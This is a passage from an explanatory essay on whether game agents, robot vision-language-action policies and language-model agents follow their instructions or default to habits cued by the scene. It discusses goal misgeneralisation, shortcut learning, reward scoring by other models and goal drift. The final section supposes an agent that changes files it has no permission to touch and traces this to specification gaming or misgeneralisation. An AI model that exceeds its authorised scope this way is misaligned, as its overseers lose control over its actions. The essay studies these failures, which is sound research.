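Bolton and colleagues made their tests stricter than those used for SIMA. In some tasks, the on-screen sign of success had to stay visible for several seconds. In others, the agent failed if it kept acting too long after finishing. These rules exclude some accidental successes, such as when an agent opens the right menu while passing through several. The tests also include sequences in which the agent receives a new instruction after completing the previous one.

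In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's success rate and came close to experienced human players under the same time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and the human players did better without them. SIMA 2 was nearly as good as people at interacting with things and handling objects, but clearly worse at combat and gathering resources.

The researchers kept two games out of training to measure performance on them. ASKA is a Viking survival game, and MineDojo is a collection of tasks in the building game Minecraft, from which they chose 50. SIMA 2 outperformed SIMA by over 10% in both. In Minecraft, SIMA completed only two kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, whereas SIMA 2 completed 26 kinds. These figures count the kinds of task completed, so SIMA 2's success rate was not necessarily 52%.

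People who knew video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft succeeded on their first attempts in about 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. Bolton and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison with SIMA 2. People more often ran out of time, while SIMA 2 more often failed because it explored badly.

The SIMA 2 paper lists four limitations: long tasks with many steps, a short memory, precise control of the keyboard and mouse, and understanding complicated 3D scenes. These are limits on ability, but they also make obedience harder to judge. An agent that explores badly in an unfamiliar game may end up at the nearest interesting thing, and to an observer this looks much like a preference for it.

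Training on gameplay also made SIMA 2 lose some of Gemini's general ability. By the end of training, it scored about 15% lower than the original model on competition mathematics problems and almost 20% lower on difficult science questions. Bolton and colleagues call the losses modest. Because the tests used written questions, they provide little evidence about whether the agent still understands instructions in the middle of a game.

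### Looking for swaps and conflicts

The SIMA 2 report has no ablation without language and no scored conflict test. Its sequences of instructions come closest to a swap test, since the goal changes while the game continues. But completing one task changes the world before the next begins, and the task setter may choose the next instruction because it follows naturally. For example, "pick up the axe" followed by "chop down the tree" would be a poor test of whether the agent reads the second instruction.

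A demonstration in the report's appendix looks more like a conflict test. A user tells the agent to do the opposite of whatever they say from then on. The agent then goes left when told to "go right", and equips the item with the highest key number when told to equip the one with the lowest. It applies the instruction slightly too broadly, also contradicting the user's parting remark that the game was nice to play.

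The conflict in this demonstration is between an earlier sentence and a later one, since nothing in the scene favours going right over going left. SIMA 2 also had help from Gemini Pro, which watched the game, remembered the rule and sent it instructions, so SIMA 2 may have just received "go left" and obeyed. Bolton and colleagues say that SIMA 2 by itself usually follows the immediate instruction and makes less use of what the user said earlier. If a user gives a standing order at the start, such as "don't touch the villagers' food", and later says "find something to eat", an agent that attends mainly to the latest instruction may take the food.

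A scored test could use the existing games. The researchers could pick states in which an agent without language almost always does the same thing, such as gathering berries, and instruct SIMA 2 to do something else there that it does reliably elsewhere. If its success rate dropped in those states, the habit would be competing with the instruction. The researchers already had an agent without language for the first SIMA and could have used it to choose the states.

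### Tasks and rewards from other models

SIMA 2 can also practise without human demonstrations. In a new game, a Gemini model called the task setter proposes an instruction based on the current state. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts and repeats the process. The researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of recordings.

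The researchers first tried this in ASKA with a fixed set of tasks. SIMA 2 initially reached a score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it reached 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours. The same model scored both the training and these results, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's scoring biases. A second experiment provides better evidence. SIMA 2 practised on tasks from the setter, and the researchers then directed it by hand through the early stages of the game. It got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

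The task setter affects how predictable the goal is. The researchers asked the setter for instructions that SIMA 2 could probably carry out from the current state. This avoids wasting practice on impossible tasks, but it also ties the instruction to the scene, as a human setter does. If the setter instead listed five incompatible instructions for each state and a program picked one at random, an agent with a fixed habit, such as putting out every campfire it finds, would succeed at most 20% of the time.

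Other parts of the setup could discourage such habits. The scoring model rewards directness as well as completion, so it should penalise an agent that stops for berries on the way to a house. The setter can also use the agent's results to propose more of the tasks it fails. If a habit makes the agent fail a certain kind of request, that kind may therefore come up more often, much as regret-based methods return to levels that expose an agent's weaknesses. This depends on the scoring model detecting the failure. The model scores behaviour in the same scene and might reward something sensible that wasn't requested, in which case training would strengthen the habit. Bolton and colleagues do not compare ways of choosing tasks, so the balance of these effects is unknown.

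SIMA 2 also practised in worlds generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that turns a description or picture into a scene the agent can move through. It trained on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and improved on nearly all of them. It also improved on most of the test tasks, such as going to a red mushroom, which were set in natural scenes. Most of these tasks involve walking to something. If a scene has one obvious point of interest and the task is to reach it, an agent could often succeed by walking up to whatever stands out, without reading the instruction. A candy store contains many other things to approach, so this shortcut probably worked better on some tasks than others.

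### Later game agents

Other developers have seen the same habits. Lumine, an agent from the Chinese company ByteDance, first learned from gameplay without instructions. *Lumine* (2025) reports that this version readily interacted with nearby objects, characters and enemies, but had trouble breaking its "behavioral inertia", for example to travel to a particular place. The developers then trained it on about 200 hours of play with instructions, hoping that language would overcome these tendencies. They produced the instructions by labelling recorded play afterwards, starting from 38 categories of activity. The labels therefore describe what players chose to do, and inertia shaped many of those choices too.

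*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) replaces the human players with programs. A coding agent writes a game, with scenes, instructions and tests of success, and a teacher program that plays it. The teacher receives the instruction and has full access to the game's internal state. A student model receives only the instruction and the current image, and learns by imitating the teacher's successful attempts. The instruction causes the actions, as in paired human play, and no player drifts to unrelated activities.

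Whether the student needs to read the instruction still depends on how the program combines scenes and goals. In one generated family of games, the scenery, characters, camera angle and wording of the instruction all vary, but every episode involves fighting in an arena. If an arena always means a fight, the student can ignore the instruction. Collecting ten different instructions for the same arena from human players would be slow and costly, but a coding agent could easily write them.

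DeepMind has since moved part of the agent into the world generator. In *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), Gemini models help steer the generated worlds. According to the French article *Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4*, Gemini 3.8 Flash follows the generated images, divides a goal into steps and checks that each action succeeds. Users can also add objects and characters by typing a request while the world is running. This would make conflict tests easy to build. For example, an experimenter could instruct an agent to go to the red house and then add a villager who beckons from the blue one.

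In October 2026, DeepMind researchers reported that four agents based on Gemini 4 Argon had defeated the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final enemy, without human help. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reports that this took about 27 hours, during which the agents wrote and ran 2,783 programs and died 605 times. They controlled their characters through a software library instead of a screen and keyboard, so the result is hard to compare with SIMA 2's 26 kinds of Minecraft task. The result is impressive evidence that agents can pursue a distant goal through thousands of steps, but weak evidence that they pursue a goal because they were given it, since Minecraft players normally set out to defeat the dragon anyway. A harder test of obedience would be to ask the same agents to build a farm beside the dragon's portal and never go through it.

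## Instructions that conflict with the usual task: robots and language-model agents

SIMA 2's developers did not score their agent on requests that went against what the scene suggested. Robotics researchers have run tests of this kind since 2025, mostly on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a sentence and output a robot arm's movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, train it on recordings from many robots, and then train it further on demonstrations of particular tasks, a step called fine-tuning.

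Most of the tests use LIBERO, the family of simulated tasks that includes LIBERO-Goal. Its standard version has 40 tasks in four groups of ten. The gain from reading the instruction is 0.9 in the Goal group, where all the tasks share one scene. It is close to zero in the other groups (Spatial, Object and Long), where nearly every task has its own arrangement of objects.

### Removing, scrambling and rewording the instruction

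Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instruction when testing three policies that had been trained on LIBERO. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an open model, fell from 98% to 10% in the Goal group, the highest rate that a policy ignoring the goal can reach there. It stayed at 98% in the Object group and fell only from 95% to 85% in the Long group. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, also fell to 10% in the Goal group but still succeeded in 57% to 72% of episodes in the other groups.

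Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, ran the same test on OpenVLA-OFT. They too found almost no loss in the Object group, but they report a significant loss only in the Long group. They attribute it to long tasks depending more on the instruction. This conflicts with Fang and colleagues' figures, in which the Goal group lost 88 points and the Long group about 10. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) supports Fang and colleagues' result. It replaced every instruction with one generic command, such as "do something". A modified version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, still succeeded in 96% of the Object episodes and 69% of the Long ones, but in only 5% of the Goal ones.

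Nonsense instructions have much the same effect as no instruction. In a demonstration in *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a policy that normally put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket made nearly the same movements when its instruction was "xxx" or a string of random letters. With the bottle removed, the gripper closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. With a can of alphabet soup in its place, the robot picked up the soup, although the instruction still named the dressing. These are single cases rather than rates, but they suggest that the policy had learned a movement for the scene.

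Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning is a weaker test, because a policy that ignores its instruction will pass it. Across ten models, Fei and colleagues found that rewording lowered success by 25 points on average, the second smallest loss among the seven kinds of change they tried. They suspected that the models were paying little attention to the words, so they then removed them. Still, the loss suggests that the words had some influence, or at least that unfamiliar ones could disrupt the policy. *RoboSeed* (October 2026) reports that a newer policy, ABot-M0, succeeded on 83.9% of 1,537 tasks with altered instructions, but states that its results do not demonstrate an understanding of all variations in language.

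### Asking for a different task

The informative test is to keep the scene and give the robot a different task that it could do there. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 such tasks for LIBERO's scenes, some involving objects that the policies never encountered in fine-tuning. For each episode, they recorded whether the robot did what it was told and whether it did the scene's usual task instead.

| | Usual instruction: success | No instruction: success | New instruction: does the new task | New instruction: does the usual task |
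|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0 shows why an ablation test is not enough. It loses most of its ability when the instruction disappears, so it seems to depend on what it is told. But when a new instruction conflicts with the scene, it does the usual task almost five times as often as the one it was asked to do. The unfamiliar empty input probably disrupts π0's movements, while an ordinary sentence, even one that asks for something else, lets it carry on as usual.

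*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) tests which parts of an instruction π0.5 responds to, using 59 new tasks that start from exactly the same scenes as LIBERO's original tasks. Each new task was run 20 times. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When the instruction named a different object to pick up, it succeeded 29% of the time. When the instruction named a different place to put the same object, such as the stove instead of the plate, it failed in all 260 episodes. Success on the object tasks ranged from 0% to 80%, and Hou and Zhao suspect that the successes came where a new request happened to match a pattern from training.

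Hou and Zhao measured only success, so some of their failures could be clumsiness. Fang and colleagues also recorded which objects the gripper touched. π0.5 touched the requested object in 31% of episodes and the usual one in 66%, so most failures began with reaching for the wrong object. When they removed the usual object from one set of scenes and gave the same new instructions, π0.5's success rate rose from 24% to 54%, and its rate of touching the right object rose from 39% to 69%. This suggests that in at least 30% of episodes, the robot could probably have done the task but didn't while the familiar object was in view, though the less cluttered table may account for part of the rise. The robot still failed in 46% of episodes without the usual object, which may reflect a lack of skill.

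Fang and colleagues repeated the test with a real arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene, such as picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and gave it a single demonstration of each alternative. When told to take the left or the right cup, the robot touched the correct one in 20% and 30% of attempts, respectively. All three cups require the same grip, so inability probably doesn't explain the failures.

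These results come close to Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation. The robot skilfully carries out the wrong task, and a little further training often gets it to do the right one. In 40 attempts at four real-world tasks, π0.5 succeeded 3 times with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 times with one demonstration of each and 22 times with two. Unlike the agent that ran past the coin, these policies were trained without a reward. They learned from demonstrations that were correct but almost never showed two different tasks in the same scene.

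### Why more datasets can mean stronger shortcuts

The problem also occurs in policies trained on a much larger collection than LIBERO. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million robot episodes, is the largest available for testing this. In a simulator, three policies trained on it received the instruction "put the spoon on the towel", a task from one of its datasets. All three consistently picked up a can of Coke, a task that occurs only in another of its datasets. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace this to how the collection is put together.

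Open X-Embodiment combines datasets that different groups recorded separately, each with its own room, robot, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues studied 27 of them. They used pretrained image networks to turn the first image of each episode into a vector of length 1, and then measured how varied each dataset was by

diversity = 1 / E[e^(−t‖u − v‖²)],

where u and v are the vectors of two images drawn at random from the same dataset, E is the average over such pairs, and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. If all the images are identical, the diversity is 1. With t = 20, it is about 7 if every pair is a squared distance of 0.1 apart, and about 22,000 if every pair is 0.5 apart. A second measure, disparity, applies the same formula to pairs of images from different datasets.

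By these measures, each robot dataset was far less varied than the image collections used to train vision models. Even DROID, which was designed to increase variety, was several orders of magnitude less varied. The images in different robot datasets also formed separate clusters, whereas the image collections overlapped. The instructions hardly overlapped between datasets either, but they were closer together than the images, since most of them are to pick something up, put it down, or open or close something.

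The mathematics behind their explanation needs only two datasets. Let u stand for what matters to the task, such as the object and the instruction, and v for what doesn't, such as the camera position. Xing and colleagues assume that u and v are independent within each dataset, that the two datasets are equally large, and that they have no objects or camera positions in common. The link between u and v in the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

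4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of four entropies, those of u and v in each dataset. Entropy is in bits, as before.

Suppose one laboratory films from the left and moves only cups, and another films from the right and moves only bowls. Every entropy is 0, so the link is 1. The camera position determines the object, so a policy can ignore its instruction. If each laboratory instead uses four objects and four camera positions of its own, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. The camera position then narrows the object to four candidates, and the policy has to read the instruction to choose among them.

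The same calculation shows what happens as datasets accumulate. With m laboratories like these, each with its own four objects and four camera positions, the link is

2 log₂ m / (2 log₂ m + 4),

which is one third for two laboratories and two thirds for 16. The number of objects has grown from 8 to 64, but the camera position still narrows them down to four. A policy can let the camera choose the laboratory and use the instruction only to choose among that laboratory's objects. It earns full marks in training, and it fails when somebody films from the left and asks for a bowl. The goal-blind formula gives no warning, because the gain from reading the instruction is 0.75 however many laboratories contribute.

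Sharing objects or camera positions between datasets weakens the link. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on it that shrinks as the overlap grows and reaches zero when the two datasets contain all the same objects and positions. This limit can be too low, because their measure of overlap ignores proportions. If one laboratory films from the left 90% of the time and moves cups 90% of the time, and the other does each only 10% of the time, their datasets can contain all the same objects and positions. But in the combined data, 82% of the episodes filmed from the left involve cups.

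Xing and colleagues' explanation for why the policies rely more on images than on words is more tentative. Networks tend to learn first from the features that vary most, and the images in these datasets vary more than the sentences do. The paper supports this with an analysis of linear models, which may not hold for large networks.

### Testing the explanation

Xing and colleagues then deliberately built fragmented datasets. In LIBERO's Spatial group, they paired one range of camera positions with one set of object positions, and a second range with a second set. They trained three policies on the combined data and tested them with the pairings swapped. Widening the range of camera positions within each dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three policies. So did adding object positions with their instructions, except in a policy with no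 language input. The policies stopped using the shortcut before they learned to complete the tasks in the unfamiliar pairings, so an intermediate policy might no longer do the wrong task but still fail at the right one.

Raising the number of camera positions from two to ten made performance worse when the researchers gave each task its own positions. A small vision-language-action model trained on this data failed every time on new pairings of task and camera position, because the additional positions had split two datasets into ten. A generator that adds new goals and new scenes at the same time can split its training data in the same way.

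They also fine-tuned π0 on a real arm, with one object filmed from one camera and another object from a second camera. When they swapped the pairings, the robot succeeded in only 20% of attempts and scored 0.6 on a scale where 1 means that it relies fully on the shortcut. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. The success rate rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to 0, although the new data still contained neither tested pairing. Using a network to generate each scene as it would look from the other camera also helped, but less, with 55% success and a shortcut score of 0.15.

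This result is more hopeful than the theory alone would suggest. Two objects and two cameras make four pairings, and the policy learned the missing two from an object that was not a goal in the test. Apparently, training on one goal in several kinds of scene can help an agent follow other goals. However, the experiment was small, and people assigned the shortcut scores by eye. Xing and colleagues also did not identify which shortcuts policies learn from the full Open X-Embodiment dataset.

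They cite π0.5 to support their advice, because its developers largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and collected data with controlled variation. But the version that grabs the usual object in Fang and colleagues' test had that same training before it learned LIBERO's 40 tasks. Broad training evidently does not protect a policy from the effects of later training on a narrow set of tasks. Similarly, agents in Brown and Young's mazes changed their preferences when they trained on a second goal.

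### Adding the missing instructions

If the fault lies in scenes with a single task, giving each scene several tasks might help. Hou and Zhao tried this with π0.5, with mixed results. Training on 56 demonstrations of one new task raised the policy's success rate on it from about 4% to 90%, which they attributed to memorisation. Training on one original task and five new ones raised success on the new ones from 0% to 28%. But when they mixed the same five with all 40 original tasks, success was only 4%.

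Hou and Zhao call this dilution, and the theory of approximate optimisation predicts it. Limited practice probably also contributed, because both runs had the same number of training steps. That would also help explain why training on 16 new tasks alone gave a success rate of just 6%. Hou and Zhao's evidence does not establish their conclusion that current models have a fundamental difficulty with diverse instructions, because they trained on a single graphics card and adjusted only a small part of the network. Several policies in Chen and colleagues' comparison do learn LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks in one scene.

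Collecting enough alternatives by hand takes a lot of work, so *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates them from existing recordings. Suppose a wheeled robot drove straight down a path. CAST first divides the recording into simple pieces, such as "go forward" or "turn left". At the boundaries between pieces, a vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) uses the image to propose something else the robot could have done, such as turning right at the orange table, along with the matching simple command. A small policy that follows only the simple commands then produces the movements, and CAST stores them as an alternative ending to the recording. The final policy trains on images that come with several instructions and a different action for each.

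Glossop and colleagues justify this with a lower limit on how much the instruction ℓ reveals about the action a once the policy has seen the image o:

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o),

where c is the simple command. If four commands are equally likely at a junction and each instruction implies exactly one of them, the instruction is worth at least 2 bits. If the robot always goes straight there, the limit is zero. This complements Xu and colleagues' inequality, which set an upper limit on the same quantity.

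Eleven judges rated about 70% of the generated instructions as accurate. The most common fault was a movement that did not fit the scene and would have caused a collision. Still, a navigation policy trained on these instructions beat an otherwise identical policy trained without them by 27% on 27 tasks in offices, a kitchen and a park. Glossop and colleagues also say that their method roughly doubled the success rate, so the 27% is presumably in percentage points. A robot arm trained this way also succeeded about twice as often as the standard policy when there were distracting objects on the table. Without distractors, the two did about equally well, which is what we would expect if the method improves attention to the instruction rather than skill.

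The standard arm often wavered between two plausible actions, such as putting an object in the pot or on the cloth, so this mostly tested choosing between options. Glossop and colleagues did not test whether their policies would follow an instruction that conflicted with a strong habit. The vision-language model that writes the alternatives will also tend to produce sensible ones, as human task setters do.

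### Changing the policy's output or its data

Fang and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no new demonstrations. Like SIMA's developers, they compute what the policy would do with and without the instruction, then exaggerate the difference, in this case in the arm's planned movements. When they used π0.5 itself for both calculations, success on the conflicting tasks rose from 13% to 17%. When they used a separate policy trained without instructions for the second calculation, success rose to 22%, and the robot did the usual task in 36% of episodes instead of 61%. The usual task thus became 25 percentage points less frequent, while success rose by only 9 points. Exaggerating the difference strongly also made the robot's movements less accurate.

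They also tried a standard technique from image generation, in which training sometimes blanks out the instruction so that one network learns both calculations. This made the policy worse at following new instructions, because in LIBERO, training without instructions mostly teaches a policy to act without them. On the Spatial scenes, success with new instructions fell from 24% to 4%, and the robot did the usual task 87% of the time.

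Guidance and new demonstrations work well together. In four real-world tasks, two demonstrations of each alternative raised π0.5's successes from 3 to 22 out of 40, and adding guidance raised them to 30. Guidance made the least difference without demonstrations, where three of the four tasks stayed at zero successes in ten attempts each.

Another approach is to remove the demonstrations that teach the wrong behavior. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) run a trained policy repeatedly and record which attempts succeed. For every action in those attempts, they estimate how much each training demonstration made that action more likely. A demonstration scores high if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely, and low if it did so for failed ones. This approximates the effect of leaving each demonstration out, without retraining the policy for each one. They then discard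 the lowest-scoring demonstrations and train again.

One of their tests deliberately builds a shortcut into the demonstrations. A robot has to take a book from a shelf, pulling horizontally if nothing lies on top of the book and vertically if another book is stacked on it. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls more often had a white background and vertical ones a different colour. With a white background, the trained policy often pulled horizontally even when a book was stacked on top, and the stacked book fell. It succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts. After the researchers curated the data, mainly by removing horizontal pulls in front of white backgrounds, a new policy succeeded in 84%.

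Two competing methods did much worse here. One searched for high-quality demonstrations and favoured the smoother horizontal pulls. The other compared the states in failed and successful attempts and identified the stacked book, instead of the background, as the cause of failure.

This robot had a single task and no instruction, so the experiment concerns a cue that displaces another cue rather than a goal input. The method also needs two things that a designer may not have. The failures must occur in the test attempts, which happened here because the researchers kept the background white. The data must also contain some demonstrations that break the link between background and pull direction. If every horizontal pull had a white background and every vertical pull a different one, no selection of demonstrations could have separated background from direction.

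### Language-model agents

Language models are trained on a far wider range of instructions than any robot, and agents built on them follow most requests well. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents keep to a goal over a long task by stating the goal at the start and then exposing them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the record of the agent's own actions got longer. Gopher's redundant questions were an early case of the same weakness. The models tested are now old, so their drift rates are weak evidence about current ones.

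Suppose a developer tests a new agent and finds that it does not reliably stay within its authorised scope. For example, when told to repair one program, it sometimes also changes files it has no permission to touch.

Several faults would fit that description. The model may have treated the limits on its authority as less important than the task it was given, so that only part of the instruction determined its behaviour. Training may have rewarded it for exceeding its authority to finish tasks, which would be specification gaming. Or the reward may have been correct, but completing the task and staying within scope conflicted so seldom in training that the model did not learn which should take priority. That would be goal misgeneralisation, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not fix it.

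To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how often the two conflicted in training and what reward the model received when they did. Outsiders cannot know this while the training data are unpublished. Fang and colleagues could trace π0.5's habit to LIBERO because the dataset is public and anyone can count the tasks in each scene.
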